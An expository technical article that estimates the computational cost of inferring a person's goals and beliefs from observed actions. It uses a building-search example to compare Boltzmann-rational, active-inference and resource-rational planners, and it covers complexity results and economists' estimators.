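# The computational cost of inferring human goals with active-inference, Boltzmann-rational and resource-rational planner models

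## Setting up the problem: from observed actions to a goal

Goal inference is working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its observed actions. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, someone who sees a neighbour reach the front gate, pat both pockets and turn back will infer that the neighbour has forgotten something. Psychologists study this ability as part of theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Engineers want to build it into robots and software that help people. Some proposals for AI alignment also rely on it, because it is hard for a system to do what a person wants without first finding out what that is.

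The best-developed formal account of goal inference is inverse planning. The modeller writes down how a person plans, which gives a prediction of actions from a goal and some beliefs, and then inverts this model with Bayes' rule to get a probability distribution over goals and beliefs from observed actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared this inversion to vision, which has to recover a scene from its image. They also pointed out that the inverse problem is much harder than planning. Many combinations of goal and belief fit the same few steps, so whoever does the inferring (the observer) has to consider many hypotheses about the person (the actor) and work out what the actor would have done under each. In practice, this means running the actor's planner repeatedly. The amount of computation depends on which planner the observer attributes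 to the actor, and more lifelike planners tend to need more.

### The example: looking for an object in a building

In a small example, an actor stands in one cell of a 100-cell building and has 5 actions: step north, south, east or west, or stay put. Four rooms open off the corridors, and each holds one of 4 objects. The actor wants one of these objects but may not know which room it is in. A noticeboard in the corridor shows the right room to anyone standing in front of it. The observer has a floor plan, knows which object is in each room, and watches 20 moves. These end before the actor enters any room, so the observer never sees the actor pick anything up.

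Three things about the actor are unknown:

- The goal, which is one of the 4 objects.
- The initial belief, meaning the set of rooms in which the actor thinks the object might be. Four rooms have 15 non-empty subsets, so there are 15 initial beliefs. The actor regards all the rooms in the set as equally likely.
- The precision, a number for how reliably the actor picks the better action. The observer considers 3 values.

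Together they make 4 × 15 × 3 = 180 hypotheses. For any given goal, one of the 15 beliefs is exactly right, seven include the true room along with others, and seven are false because they exclude it. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so the actor gives the excluded rooms a very small probability instead, which allows the noticeboard to correct a false belief.

The example resembles real experiments. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) used a maze in which a player looks for keys hidden in boxes to reach one of four gems. Its observer model also enumerated every combination of goal, initial belief and starting state, but it formed the beliefs by dividing k equal portions of probability among n possible states, which gives (n + k − 1)! / (k! (n − 1)!) beliefs. Three portions over four rooms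 would make 20 beliefs, including uneven ones such as two to one in favour of a particular room. The 15 sets in the example allow only equal probabilities among the rooms they include.

### The observer's posterior

Write g for the goal, b₀ for the initial belief, β for the precision and a₁ … a₂₀ for the observed moves. The observer wants the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the moves:

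P(g, b₀, β | a₁ … a₂₀) ∝ P(g) × P(b₀ | g) × P(β) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, bₜ, g, β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for all 180 hypotheses and divides each result by the total. P(g) is the goal prior, the probability that object g is the goal before the observer sees any moves. P(b₀ | g) is the belief prior, the probability that a person who wants g starts out with belief b₀. P(β) is the precision prior. The last factor is the likelihood. For each of the 20 moves, the planner computes the probability that this hypothetical actor, standing in cell sₜ with belief bₜ, would make the move aₜ, and the likelihood is the product of those probabilities.

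The likelihood is a product of the probabilities of each move, so small differences between hypotheses compound. If one hypothesis makes each of the 20 moves twice as probable as a rival does, its likelihood is about a million times higher.

In the building, the observer can compute bₜ from b₀ and the path, because the noticeboard is the only thing to read in the corridors. When the observer cannot tell what the actor saw, the formula must also sum over what the actor might have seen. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a posterior of this kind over goals and entire belief histories.

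Inferring the goal also requires inferring beliefs, because the same moves can fit different goals depending on what the actor believes. Suppose the actor walks straight towards room 3 without passing the noticeboard. All four goals predict this walk equally well when paired with the belief that the object the actor wants is in room 3. The moves alone reveal this belief but leave the goal open. The belief prior favours the object that is actually in room 3, because people are more often right than wrong about where things are. If the actor visits the noticeboard first and then turns towards room 3, the evidence for that goal is much stronger, since only someone who wants that object has a reason to turn that way.

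Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested this coupling of beliefs and desires with people in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In one animation, a hungry student leaves an office, walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected the Mexican truck round the corner, though that truck never appears. Across 73 such scenarios, the inferences of the paper's model correlated with participants' average judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A simpler model, in which the actor always knows the true state of the world, was less accurate for desires as well as beliefs, with correlations of 0.72 and about zero.

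Precision is also one of the unknowns, because an odd path may reflect either an odd goal or a careless walker. Low precision makes most paths moderately probable and none very probable, so it is a good explanation only when no goal explains the path well. In the food-truck work, the researchers fitted β to the participants' judgements (2.5 in one experiment, 1.5 in the other). Here the observer infers it along with the other unknowns.

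### MDPs, POMDPs and belief states

Planning models of this kind start from a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward or penalty for each action in each state. The actor sees the full state. The 2009 maze experiments used MDPs in which every step carries a penalty proportional to its length until the actor reaches the goal, so good plans are short paths.

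An MDP suits an actor who knows where the object is. If the actor does not know, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the framework from operations research into artificial intelligence. In the building, a state consists of a cell, which the actor sees, and the room that holds the wanted object, which the actor has to guess. This makes 400 states.

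The guess is a belief state, a probability distribution over the facts that the actor cannot see. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) treats it much as the building example does, as probabilities over the possible locations of individual objects. New observations change the belief by Bayes' rule, which in the example amounts to crossing out rooms. The actor crosses out a room on finding it empty, and the noticeboard leaves only one room. Crossing out rooms from one of the 15 sets always gives another of the 15, so the actor's belief is always one of them. In general, however, a belief can be any list of probabilities that sum to one. There are infinitely many such lists, which is much of the reason planning in POMDPs is hard.

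### The Boltzmann policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The most common choice in inverse planning is the Boltzmann policy:

P(a | s, b, g, β) = exp(β Q(s, b, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, b, a′))

Q(s, b, a) is the value, for an actor with goal g, of taking action a in cell s with belief b and planning sensibly afterwards, minus a penalty for the steps taken. The sum in the denominator runs over all 5 actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe described this rule as a soft principle of rationality, which allows for poor planning and unexplained departures from the direct path.

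At β = 0 the actor picks each of the five actions with equal probability, whatever the goal. As β grows, the actor picks the best action more often. If each step has a reward of −1, and stepping the wrong way down a corridor wastes two steps, the odds in favour of the right way are exp(2β) to 1, or about 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.5 and 55 to 1 at β = 2. The precision β is meaningful only relative to the scale of Q, so its values in different studies are not comparable. Some papers use costs instead of values and add a minus sign, which gives the same choice probabilities.

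The Boltzmann model accounts for random errors but not systematic ones. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) adopts it as a widely used model that can handle unsystematic deviations from the best plan, but acknowledges that the model leaves out other forms of approximate rationality. If an actor makes the same mistake every time for the same reason, a Boltzmann observer treats each repetition as a separate chance error.

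### Expected free energy

Active inference comes from neuroscience. Its agents carry an internal model of how hidden states of the world cause what they sense, and they act so as to bring about the sensations they prefer. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, set out the standard version for POMDPs. The modeller writes the actor's preferences as a probability distribution in which preferred outcomes are the likely ones, and the actor scores each plan π, meaning a sequence of future actions, by its expected free energy G(π). Low scores are good:

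P(π) ∝ exp(−β G(π))

This has the same form as the Boltzmann policy, and β has the same role. (The active-inference literature calls the plan π a "policy", which is easy to confuse with the rule defined above.) To predict a single move, the observer adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin with it.

The difference lies in G. Write o for future observations, s for future states, P(o | π) for what the actor expects to observe under the plan, and C(o) for the preferred distribution. D[p ‖ q] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q and is zero when they match. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and E is an average over what the actor predicts. The first form is risk plus ambiguity:

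G(π) = D[P(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

Risk is the gap between what the actor expects to observe and what it wants to observe. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would remain even if the actor knew the state. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates ambiguity with a person who lost their keys at night and looks under the streetlight first, because there they can see whether the keys are on the ground.

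The second form has preferred outcomes and information gain:

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[D[P(s | o, π) ‖ P(s | π)]]

The first term is small when the actor expects observations it prefers. The second is the expected information gain, which is how far, on average, an observation would move the actor's belief about the state. This term is subtracted, so a plan from which the actor expects to learn more gets a lower score.

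Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, proved that the two forms are equal. The expected information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, and substituting this into the second form gives the first. Da Costa and colleagues (2020) also use the term "risk", but they measure it over states instead of observations, which gives only an upper bound on the quantity above. Champion and colleagues also found that the link between the two versions restricts which preferences a modeller can specify. For example, if each of two states produces its own typical observation 60% of the time and the other state's 40% of the time, no preference over states corresponds to wanting the first observation 80% of the time.

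The noticeboard example shows how the two forms work. Suppose the actor thinks all four rooms are possible and looks one step ahead, either to a cell in front of the board or to a bare stretch of corridor. The five possible readings are nothing and the names of the four rooms. Suppose also that the actor prefers all five equally, so C(o) is 1/5 for each.

| Next cell | Risk | Ambiguity | −E[ln C(o)] | Information gain | G |
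|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the board | 0.22 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Bare corridor | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

Both forms give the same totals, and the cells differ by ln 4, the information gained by learning which of the four rooms is right. With β = 1, the actor steps to the board four times as often as to the corridor. How much curiosity the actor shows depends on the modeller's choice of C. If C puts half of the preference on reading nothing and an eighth on each room name, the two cells tie at 0.69. An observer who gets C wrong will therefore misread detours.

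### Planning as inference, resource rationality and amortization

Planning as inference means computing a probability distribution over actions, given that preferred outcomes occur. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) adds a variable to the model for each time step to mark success, sets all of these variables to "yes", and computes which actions are then probable. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, similarly describe an active-inference agent as imagining that it has reached its preferred futures and looking back to see which actions led there. This helps an observer because planning and recovering rewards from behaviour become two queries in one model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. However, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026)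 warns that an actor who takes success as given may be too optimistic and assume good luck whatever it does. In the building, such an actor leans towards trying a room on a guess, because the guess was right in every future where it led to success. The term "planning as inference" is also used for several different computations. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, found no consistency in the literature about which type of inference it means, and showed that the usual types are adequate only where chance plays a small part.

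Resource rationality is the idea that people make the best use of limited computation. A resource-rational planner stops thinking when further thought would not improve its decision enough to justify the extra computation. A resource-bounded planner has a limited search budget, which it may or may not use well. Both make systematic errors, whereas the Boltzmann model's errors are random. For example, an actor who looks three steps ahead will repeatedly miss a shortcut that only appears at the fourth step.

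Amortization means training a network once to give quick approximate answers instead of computing each one from scratch. The network can replace either the actor's planner or the observer's whole inference. Baker and colleagues (2017) suggested the second use, with deep networks producing fast first guesses in routine cases. Active inference keeps revising its models while behaviour unfolds, and Murray-Smith and colleagues think this kind of adaptation may be harder with amortized methods.

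### Four features of human planning

Four features of human behavior make the active-inference model attractive, and anyone who replaces it with a model that needs less computation should check the replacement against them.

1. Detours to gain information. The actor walks away from all four rooms in order to read the noticeboard.
2. Plans that depend on what the actor finds. "Read the board, then go to the room it names" is not a fixed sequence of moves.
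3. Action on incomplete or false beliefs. The actor heads confidently for a room that does not hold the object.
4. Limited and variable depth of planning. The actor thinks a few steps ahead in one place and many in another.

The first three features are not unique to active inference. The student in the food-truck scenario shows all of them. He goes round the corner to look, turns back because of what he sees, and set out with a false belief. Baker and colleagues modelled him with an ordinary POMDP planner that had a Boltzmann policy and no separate reward for information. They stress that information-seeking emerges by itself in the service of the goal. If the wall had a window closer than the corner, their model would in some cases send the student to the window first. Standard active inference arguably handles the second feature less well, because it scores fixed sequences of actions.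 *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that it is guaranteed to maximise reward only one step ahead, whereas a recursive version called sophisticated inference does so over any finite horizon.

Active inference adds a value for information in its own right, which *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) calls an especially salient difference from classic POMDPs. The two accounts can therefore predict different actions when information is useless for the goal. If the noticeboard also carried the canteen menu, an active-inference actor whose model included the menu might walk an extra step to read it, while a classic POMDP actor who only wanted the object would not.

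The fourth feature, pruning, is separate from the expected-free-energy formula. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people stop evaluating a plan as soon as they foresee a large loss in it, and propose that an active-inference agent should likewise drop any plan that scores much worse than the best one so far. They add that pruning is inadequate for long horizons, and suggest that people may manage these by planning at several timescales at once.

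## Estimating the cost before choosing a model

An observer who inverts a planner runs one loop inside another. The outer loop goes through every hypothesis about the actor and, for each one, through every observed move. The inner loop is the planner, which works out how good each action would look to that hypothetical actor at that moment. The total is roughly:

cost ≈ hypotheses × time steps × cost of one planner call

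In the building, 180 hypotheses and 20 moves make 3,600 planner calls if the actor replans at every step. If a call takes a millisecond, the observer needs 3.6 seconds. At one second per call it needs an hour, and at one minute per call two and a half days, all to interpret 20 moves by one person. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, give the same estimate as O(GBT), for G goals, a budget of B search steps per planner call, and T time steps. (The O notation describes how fast a cost grows and ignores constant factors.)

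### When a table replaces the calls

Many of the 3,600 calls repeat the same work. If the planner always gives the same action values in the same cell with the same belief, the observer can compute these values once per goal and look them up afterwards. The table for one goal has 100 cells × 15 beliefs × 5 actions = 7,500 entries. Four tables are enough for all 180 hypotheses, because the initial belief only determines where in the table the actor starts, and the Boltzmann policy applies the precision after Q is known. (In this building the four tables even come out identical, since every object is equally hard to find. In most problems the goals differ in their rewards, and each needs its own table.)

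Economists and many researchers who infer rewards from behaviour use "soft" values, which allow for randomness in the actor's later choices as well as the current one. Q then depends on the precision, so the observer needs 4 × 3 = 12 tables.

Filling in a table takes more work than a single call from a single cell. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard counts for an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions. Successive approximation repeatedly updates the value of every state, at about |A||S|² operations per sweep. Policy iteration needs only a few rounds, but each takes about |S|³ operations. The building has 1,500 states if each pair of cell and belief counts as one, so a sweep takes 11 million operations and a round takes 3.4 billion. These figures assume that any state can lead to any other. But a step along a corridor leads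 to only one cell and one belief, or to a few possible beliefs in front of the noticeboard. A program that exploits this needs only thousands of updates per sweep.

The observer cannot use a table when there are too many situations to list, or when the planner's output depends on more than the current cell and belief, as it does if the actor carries a half-finished plan from one step to the next or learns how the building works along the way. The observer can still avoid planning twice for the same situation. Once the actor has read the noticeboard, the 15 initial beliefs for a given goal merge into one. If that happens on move 8, the observer needs 180 calls for each of the first 8 moves and 12 for each of the remaining 12, or 1,584 in total.

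### What makes an environment rich

In this section, an environment is rich if at least one of five quantities is large: the number of states, the number of hidden facts, the horizon (how many steps ahead the actor plans), the number of agents, or the number of possible goals.

| What grows | What becomes more expensive | Example in the building |
|---|---|---|
| States | Each planner call | Ten doors that may be open or shut turn 100 cells into 102,400 states |
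| Hidden facts | Each planner call, and the number of hypotheses | An actor who keeps track of all four objects has 24 possible arrangements, and 16.8 million sets of arrangements in place of 15 sets of rooms |
| Horizon | Each planner call | There are 125 sequences of three moves and 9.8 million sequences of ten |
| Agents | Each planner call, and the number of hypotheses | Two people have 10,000 joint positions and 25 joint actions, and each may have beliefs about the other |
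| Possible goals | The number of hypotheses | An actor who may want any combination of 20 objects has about a million possible goals |

In each row, a small addition to the scenario multiplies the computation. Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. If d quantities describe the state and each can take N values, there are N^d states. For continuous quantities, Rawat and Rust cite a proof that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in d in the worst case. Hidden facts make goal inference particularly hard because they lengthen both loops, giving the actor more to plan around and the observer more beliefs to consider.

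### How hard planning is in general

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of size n. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest problems in a class are called complete for that class. Nobody has proved that every NP-hard or PSPACE-complete problem needs more than polynomial time, but most computer scientists believe they do.

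The difference between n² and 2ⁿ steps matters even for small inputs. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, calculate running times for both on the same hypothetical machine. An algorithm that needs n² steps takes 4 milliseconds for an input of size 20 and 25 milliseconds for size 50. One that needs 2ⁿ steps takes 10.5 seconds for size 20 and 130,312 days, or more than 350 years, for size 50.

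*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that an actor who sees the full state can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states. It also shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete for an actor who sees only part of the state and plans over a finite horizon, which makes a polynomial-time solution even less likely than for NP-complete problems. This is roughly because an actor who sees the full state needs one decision per state and time step, whereas an actor who sees only part of it may need a different decision for every history of observations. With only two possible observations per step, there are about a million histories after 20 steps.

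Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that MDPs are among the hardest problems in P, which probably means that using many processors can't make solving a single MDP much faster. This limit matters less to the observer, who can give each of the 180 hypotheses its own processor.

A running time that is polynomial in the number of states can still be long when there are many states. The ten doors in the table take one line to describe, but they multiply the number of states by 1,024. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* notes more generally that when a system has a very compact description, it can be provably impossible to compute an optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of that description.

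One way to reduce the computation is to assume that the actor uses only simple policies. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy with a short description belongs to a class that is contained in PSPACE and that most theorists think is smaller than PSPACE. The problem is still at least as hard as NP-complete problems, so the assumption helps only to a limited extent.

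Active inference does not avoid POMDP planning either. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) proves that, when an agent makes observations and then commits to a final choice, recursively minimising expected free energy gives the same policy as solving a POMDP with a bonus for information gain. The bonus changes which plan is best, but the planner still has to search the same possible beliefs.

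### How hard goal inference is, apart from planning

Finding the most probable goal could be hard even if planning took no computation and the observer already had the probability of every action under every goal. Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, examined this problem for the three models from the 2009 maze experiments, in which the actor has one fixed goal, a goal that changes over time, or a series of subgoals serving a larger goal. All three are tractable because the time needed for inference is exponential only in treewidth, a measure of how interconnected the variables are, and their treewidth is at most five however long the observer watches.

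Inferring goals becomes difficult when the actor may have several at once. In Blokpoel's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble. In the kitchen, he puts aside a sour apple and happily eats a candy bar. She infers that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet. If an actor may or may not have each of k goals, there are 2ᵏ possible combinations.

Blokpoel proved that finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Blokpoel's construction makes each variable a goal and each clause an observed action, which has probability one if the goals satisfy the clause and zero otherwise. A combination of goals that gives every action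 probability one is therefore a solution to the formula. The problem remains hard with a long record of actions, and even with only one, because a single action can depend on all the goals at once.

Which restrictions help? Zeppi and Blokpoel summarise results that Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues published in 2013. "Tractable" here means that any exponential growth depends only on the quantities that the restriction keeps small. Two combinations are sufficient:

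- few simultaneous goals, with few possible values for each goal
- one explanation that is much more probable than the rest, with few possible values for each goal

Limiting the numbers of observed and available actions is not enough to make goal inference tractable, even if either the number of simultaneous goals or the number of values per goal is also limited. Every known tractability result requires few values per goal. In an earlier paper, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues took this condition for granted, because they assumed in their proofs that every variable has a bounded number of values.

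The building is an easy case, with one goal that can take four values. But these results cover only the outer loop, since the action probabilities are part of the input. If the actor plans under partial observability, computing one of those probabilities may require solving a POMDP. Blokpoel points out that adding variables for beliefs to the maze models could change the results.

Blokpoel notes that even approximating the most probable explanation is intractable for unrestricted networks of variables, so an approximate method needs an argument that it is fast and accurate on the problems at hand.

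### Worst cases and typical cases

A worst-case result describes the hardest inputs of each size, as the size grows without limit. It doesn't show that a particular building is hard, or that most buildings are. Someone walking down a corridor is unlikely to behave in a way that encodes a 3SAT formula. The building in the example is a POMDP, but its noticeboard is always right and its actor can hold only 15 different beliefs, so the problem fits in a small table.

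A polynomial-time algorithm can still require a lot of computation. In the building with ten doors, one round of policy iteration would take about 10¹⁵ operations unless the program exploited the building's structure.

Rawat and Rust say there is no formal proof that neural networks and randomisation break the curse of dimensionality, but they regard the success of deep reinforcement learning at chess and Go as a reason for optimism about large problems. This seems the right attitude for an observer too. The complexity results are a good reason not to expect one exact method to work everywhere. An observer can find out whether a given model is practical to run by counting the hypotheses, timing a planner call on a realistic case, and measuring how the time changes when the case gets slightly bigger.

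### Proposing only plausible goals

With any of these planners, the observer can reduce computation by considering fewer hypotheses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied how to do this when there are many possible goals. In their Block Words task, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word of three to eight letters, and the observer guesses the word. The available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario.

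Their algorithm extends sequential inverse plan search, which tracks a set of hypotheses about an actor with a limited search budget. After each action it does the following:

1. It proposes N new words that complete a partial stack, using a model of which letters tend to follow which.
2. It simulates how an actor spelling each new word would have behaved from the start, and weights the word by how well this explains the observed actions, correcting for how likely it was to propose that word.
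3. It updates the weights of the words it already had.
4. It resamples the whole collection down to at most N words.

For example, a stack reading "ink" suggests "pink". If the actor then puts the T on top of the P, "pink" is still a natural completion of the letters, but someone spelling it would be unlikely to cover the block they needed next. The planner gives that move a low probability if the goal is "pink", so "pink" drops out of the likely goals.

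The researchers compared this method with exact inference over all the words, and with proposals that no planner checked. The figures below come from a laptop running the faster of two planner settings. Accuracy is the average probability that a method assigned to the true word.

| Method | Seconds per action | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over all words | 7.31 | 0.153 |
| Proposals checked by planning, N = 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 |
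| Proposals checked by planning, N = 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 |
| Proposals alone, N = 50 | 0.003 | 0.146 |

With two hypotheses (N = 2), the method is about 90 times as fast as exact inference and slightly more accurate on average. It is probably more accurate partly because the accuracy measure favors concentrating on a few words, and partly because the researchers designed the scenarios by hand, so the true words didn't come from the model's own prior. But a single run with N = 2 is unreliable. The standard deviation of the probability given to the true word was 0.218, compared with 0.049 with N = 50.

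The method also matched people's guesses more closely than exact inference did. One hundred participants each watched eight of the 16 scenarios, typing in guesses and deleting them as the stacks grew. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions of guesses, the model with N = 2 scored about 0.35 against the participants and exact inference scored 0.31. Comparing one half of the participants with the other half gave 0.44.

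The method's main weakness is that it cannot give weight to a goal it never proposes. When the true word was "chump", the two-hypothesis model mostly missed it until the last step, as did most participants. Exact inference gave the word a substantial probability two steps earlier. An observer who cares about unusual goals should therefore keep more hypotheses or reserve some proposals for unlikely ones.

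The saving also depends on the initial number of hypotheses. Each new proposal must be scored against all the earlier moves, which takes extra planner calls. In the building example, proposing ten combinations of goal, belief and precision after each of the 20 moves could take up to 2,290 calls, not much better than the 3,600 for full enumeration. With ten times as many hypotheses, full enumeration would need 36,000 calls, while the proposal method would still need at most 2,290. In practice it would need fewer, because repeated proposals can reuse earlier results.

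### Estimators that avoid re-solving the planning problem

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice have faced the same nested loops since the 1980s. They try to infer preferences from sequences of decisions, often to predict how people would respond to a new policy. Their data usually cover many people or long periods, and their unknowns are usually continuous numbers, such as how much people dislike a cost, rather than a short list of goals as in the building example.

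Economists' standard choice rule has the same form as the Boltzmann policy, with soft values and a precision of 1/σ, but they interpret it differently. They assume that the actor always picks the best option but that the observer can't see some of the actor's reasons, and σ measures how much these hidden reasons vary.

The direct approach is the nested fixed point algorithm, which Rust developed in the 1980s. An outer search tries values of the preference parameters θ. For each value, an inner loop solves the whole planning problem, and the algorithm then computes the probability of the observed choices. If the search tries 500 values of θ, the inner loop solves the planning problem 500 times.

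Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid most of this work in 1993. Under the Boltzmann rule, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities is proportional to the difference in value between the two actions. How often people choose each action therefore already contains information about what they expect to happen later, and the observer can read it off without planning. As Rawat and Rust explain, the method (the conditional choice probability estimator) first estimates these frequencies from the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, with weights θ, the choice probabilities become, with σ set to 1:

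π(a | s) = exp(R(s, a)·θ + e(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(R(s, a′)·θ + e(s, a′))

R(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature that a person accumulates by taking action a in state s and then choosing as people do in the data. The term e(s, a) accounts for the hidden reasons. Neither depends on θ, so the observer computes both once by solving K + 1 linear systems. After that, each trial value of θ needs only simple arithmetic. With three features, the observer solves four linear systems instead of the 500 planning problems.

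However, errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into θ. Aguirregabiria and Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood method reduces this problem by recomputing the choice probabilities from the estimated θ, re-estimating θ, and repeating. If it converges, it gives the same answer as the nested method applied to the same choice data, with fewer rounds of planning. Rawat and Rust cite recent "unnested" estimators by Oğuz and Bray (2026), which avoid the inner loop, with reported speedups of up to a thousandfold. Other new estimators learn from recorded transitions and need no explicit model of how the world responds to actions.

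These methods would be little use for interpreting a single 20-move walk. The actor visits at most 21 of the 100 cells, so the walk provides no data for estimating frequencies in most of them, and the relevant state includes a belief that the observer cannot see. The methods are more promising for preliminary work, such as estimating from months of records how much people in the building mind walking. The observer could then hold that estimate fixed while inferring goals from individual walks.

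Estimators that learn directly from recorded transitions also don't solve the problem of inferring beliefs along with preferences. Rawat and Rust show why by counting parameters. An MDP with 100 states and 5 actions has 400 free choice probabilities, but an unrestricted model of the actor's rewards, discounting and beliefs about what each action leads to has 50,401 parameters, so even unlimited data on behaviour cannot determine them all. The usual remedy is to assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about how the world responds match the facts. These estimators make that assumption implicitly.

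This is a serious restriction for goal inference, because an observer who assumes the actor has no false beliefs may infer the wrong goal when the actor walks confidently to the wrong room.

An observer can also infer beliefs when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, and used this to estimate what they believed about their chances with different serves. When neither beliefs nor rewards are known, more varied evidence can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies its rewards up to a constant, but the proof still assumes that the agent's understanding of both environments is known.

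## Using a Boltzmann-rational planner

The simplest planner in common use also assumes that the actor has no false beliefs. It plans over states, so in the building the actor knows which room holds the object and walks there. The observer no longer has to consider 15 initial beliefs, which reduces the number of hypotheses from 180 to 12 (4 goals × 3 precisions). The observer computes the distance from every cell to each room, converts the distances into action probabilities, and multiplies the probabilities of the actions along the observed path.

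### From distances to a posterior

The usual way to get the distances is value iteration, the successive approximation described above. For one goal, the program gives the target room a value of 0 and every other cell a very low number. In each sweep it updates every cell s and action a:

Q(s, a) = −1 + V(s′)

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the cell that the action leads to, and −1 is the reward for each step. The first sweep gives the right value to cells next to the room, the second to cells two steps away, and so on. If no cell is more than 20 steps from any room, 20 sweeps are enough. One goal takes 100 cells × 5 actions × 20 sweeps = 10,000 updates, and four goals take 40,000, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

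A shortest-path search is faster still. When all steps are the same length, a search that spreads outwards from the room processes each cell once, which takes about 500 updates per goal. In a building too large to search completely, A-star search skips most cells by using an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) run this search backwards from the goal to the actor's current position, because most of the distances it finds stay valid when the actor moves. Value iteration remains useful when actions have uncertain results, such as waiting for a lift that may not come.

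The planner then uses the softmax formula to turn values into Boltzmann probabilities. For example, if an actor is in a straight corridor and its goal lies to the east, a step west wastes two steps, while staying put or walking north or south into a wall wastes one. At β = 1, the actor goes east with probability 0.45, goes west with probability 0.06, and stands still with probability 0.49. Few people who know where they are going stand still half the time, so a precision of β = 1 is low for walking. At β = 2, the probability of going east rises to 0.70.

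For 12 hypotheses and 20 moves, the observer looks up the probability of each move under each hypothesis, 240 in all, and puts them into the formula for the posterior. Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities, since the products quickly become tiny. Planning takes nearly all the computation, and the observer doesn't need to repeat it for a second walk through the same building.

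### When precision costs extra

The optimal values don't depend on the precision β, so the observer can try another β by recomputing the softmax for each of the 20 moves under each of the 4 goals. Trying 100 values of β would take 8,000 softmax calculations and no further planning.

This saving depends on a slightly odd assumption. The actor may slip at any moment, but plans as if it will never slip again. The soft values mentioned earlier remove the inconsistency, and they are standard in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an actor who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The best policy for such an actor is a Boltzmann policy, but its values come from a different recursion, with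 a smooth function in place of the maximum:

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a))

Every update now depends on precision, so the 12 tables, one for each combination of goal and precision, take 3 × 40,000 = 120,000 updates. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), the soft values also depend on precision, because the objective that defines them includes a temperature (the inverse of precision).

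The two kinds of value also imply different behaviour. At β = 1, a place with two equally short routes to the goal has a soft value 0.69 higher than a place with one, so a soft actor favours places with many options. In the building, choosing at random among five actions at β = 1 earns a bonus of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 per step, which exceeds the penalty of 1 per step. With no deadline, this actor would do best never to arrive, and the values would grow without limit. To prevent this, the modeller has to add a deadline, discount the future, or keep β above 1.61. A precision fitted with optimal values is therefore not safe to reuse with soft ones.

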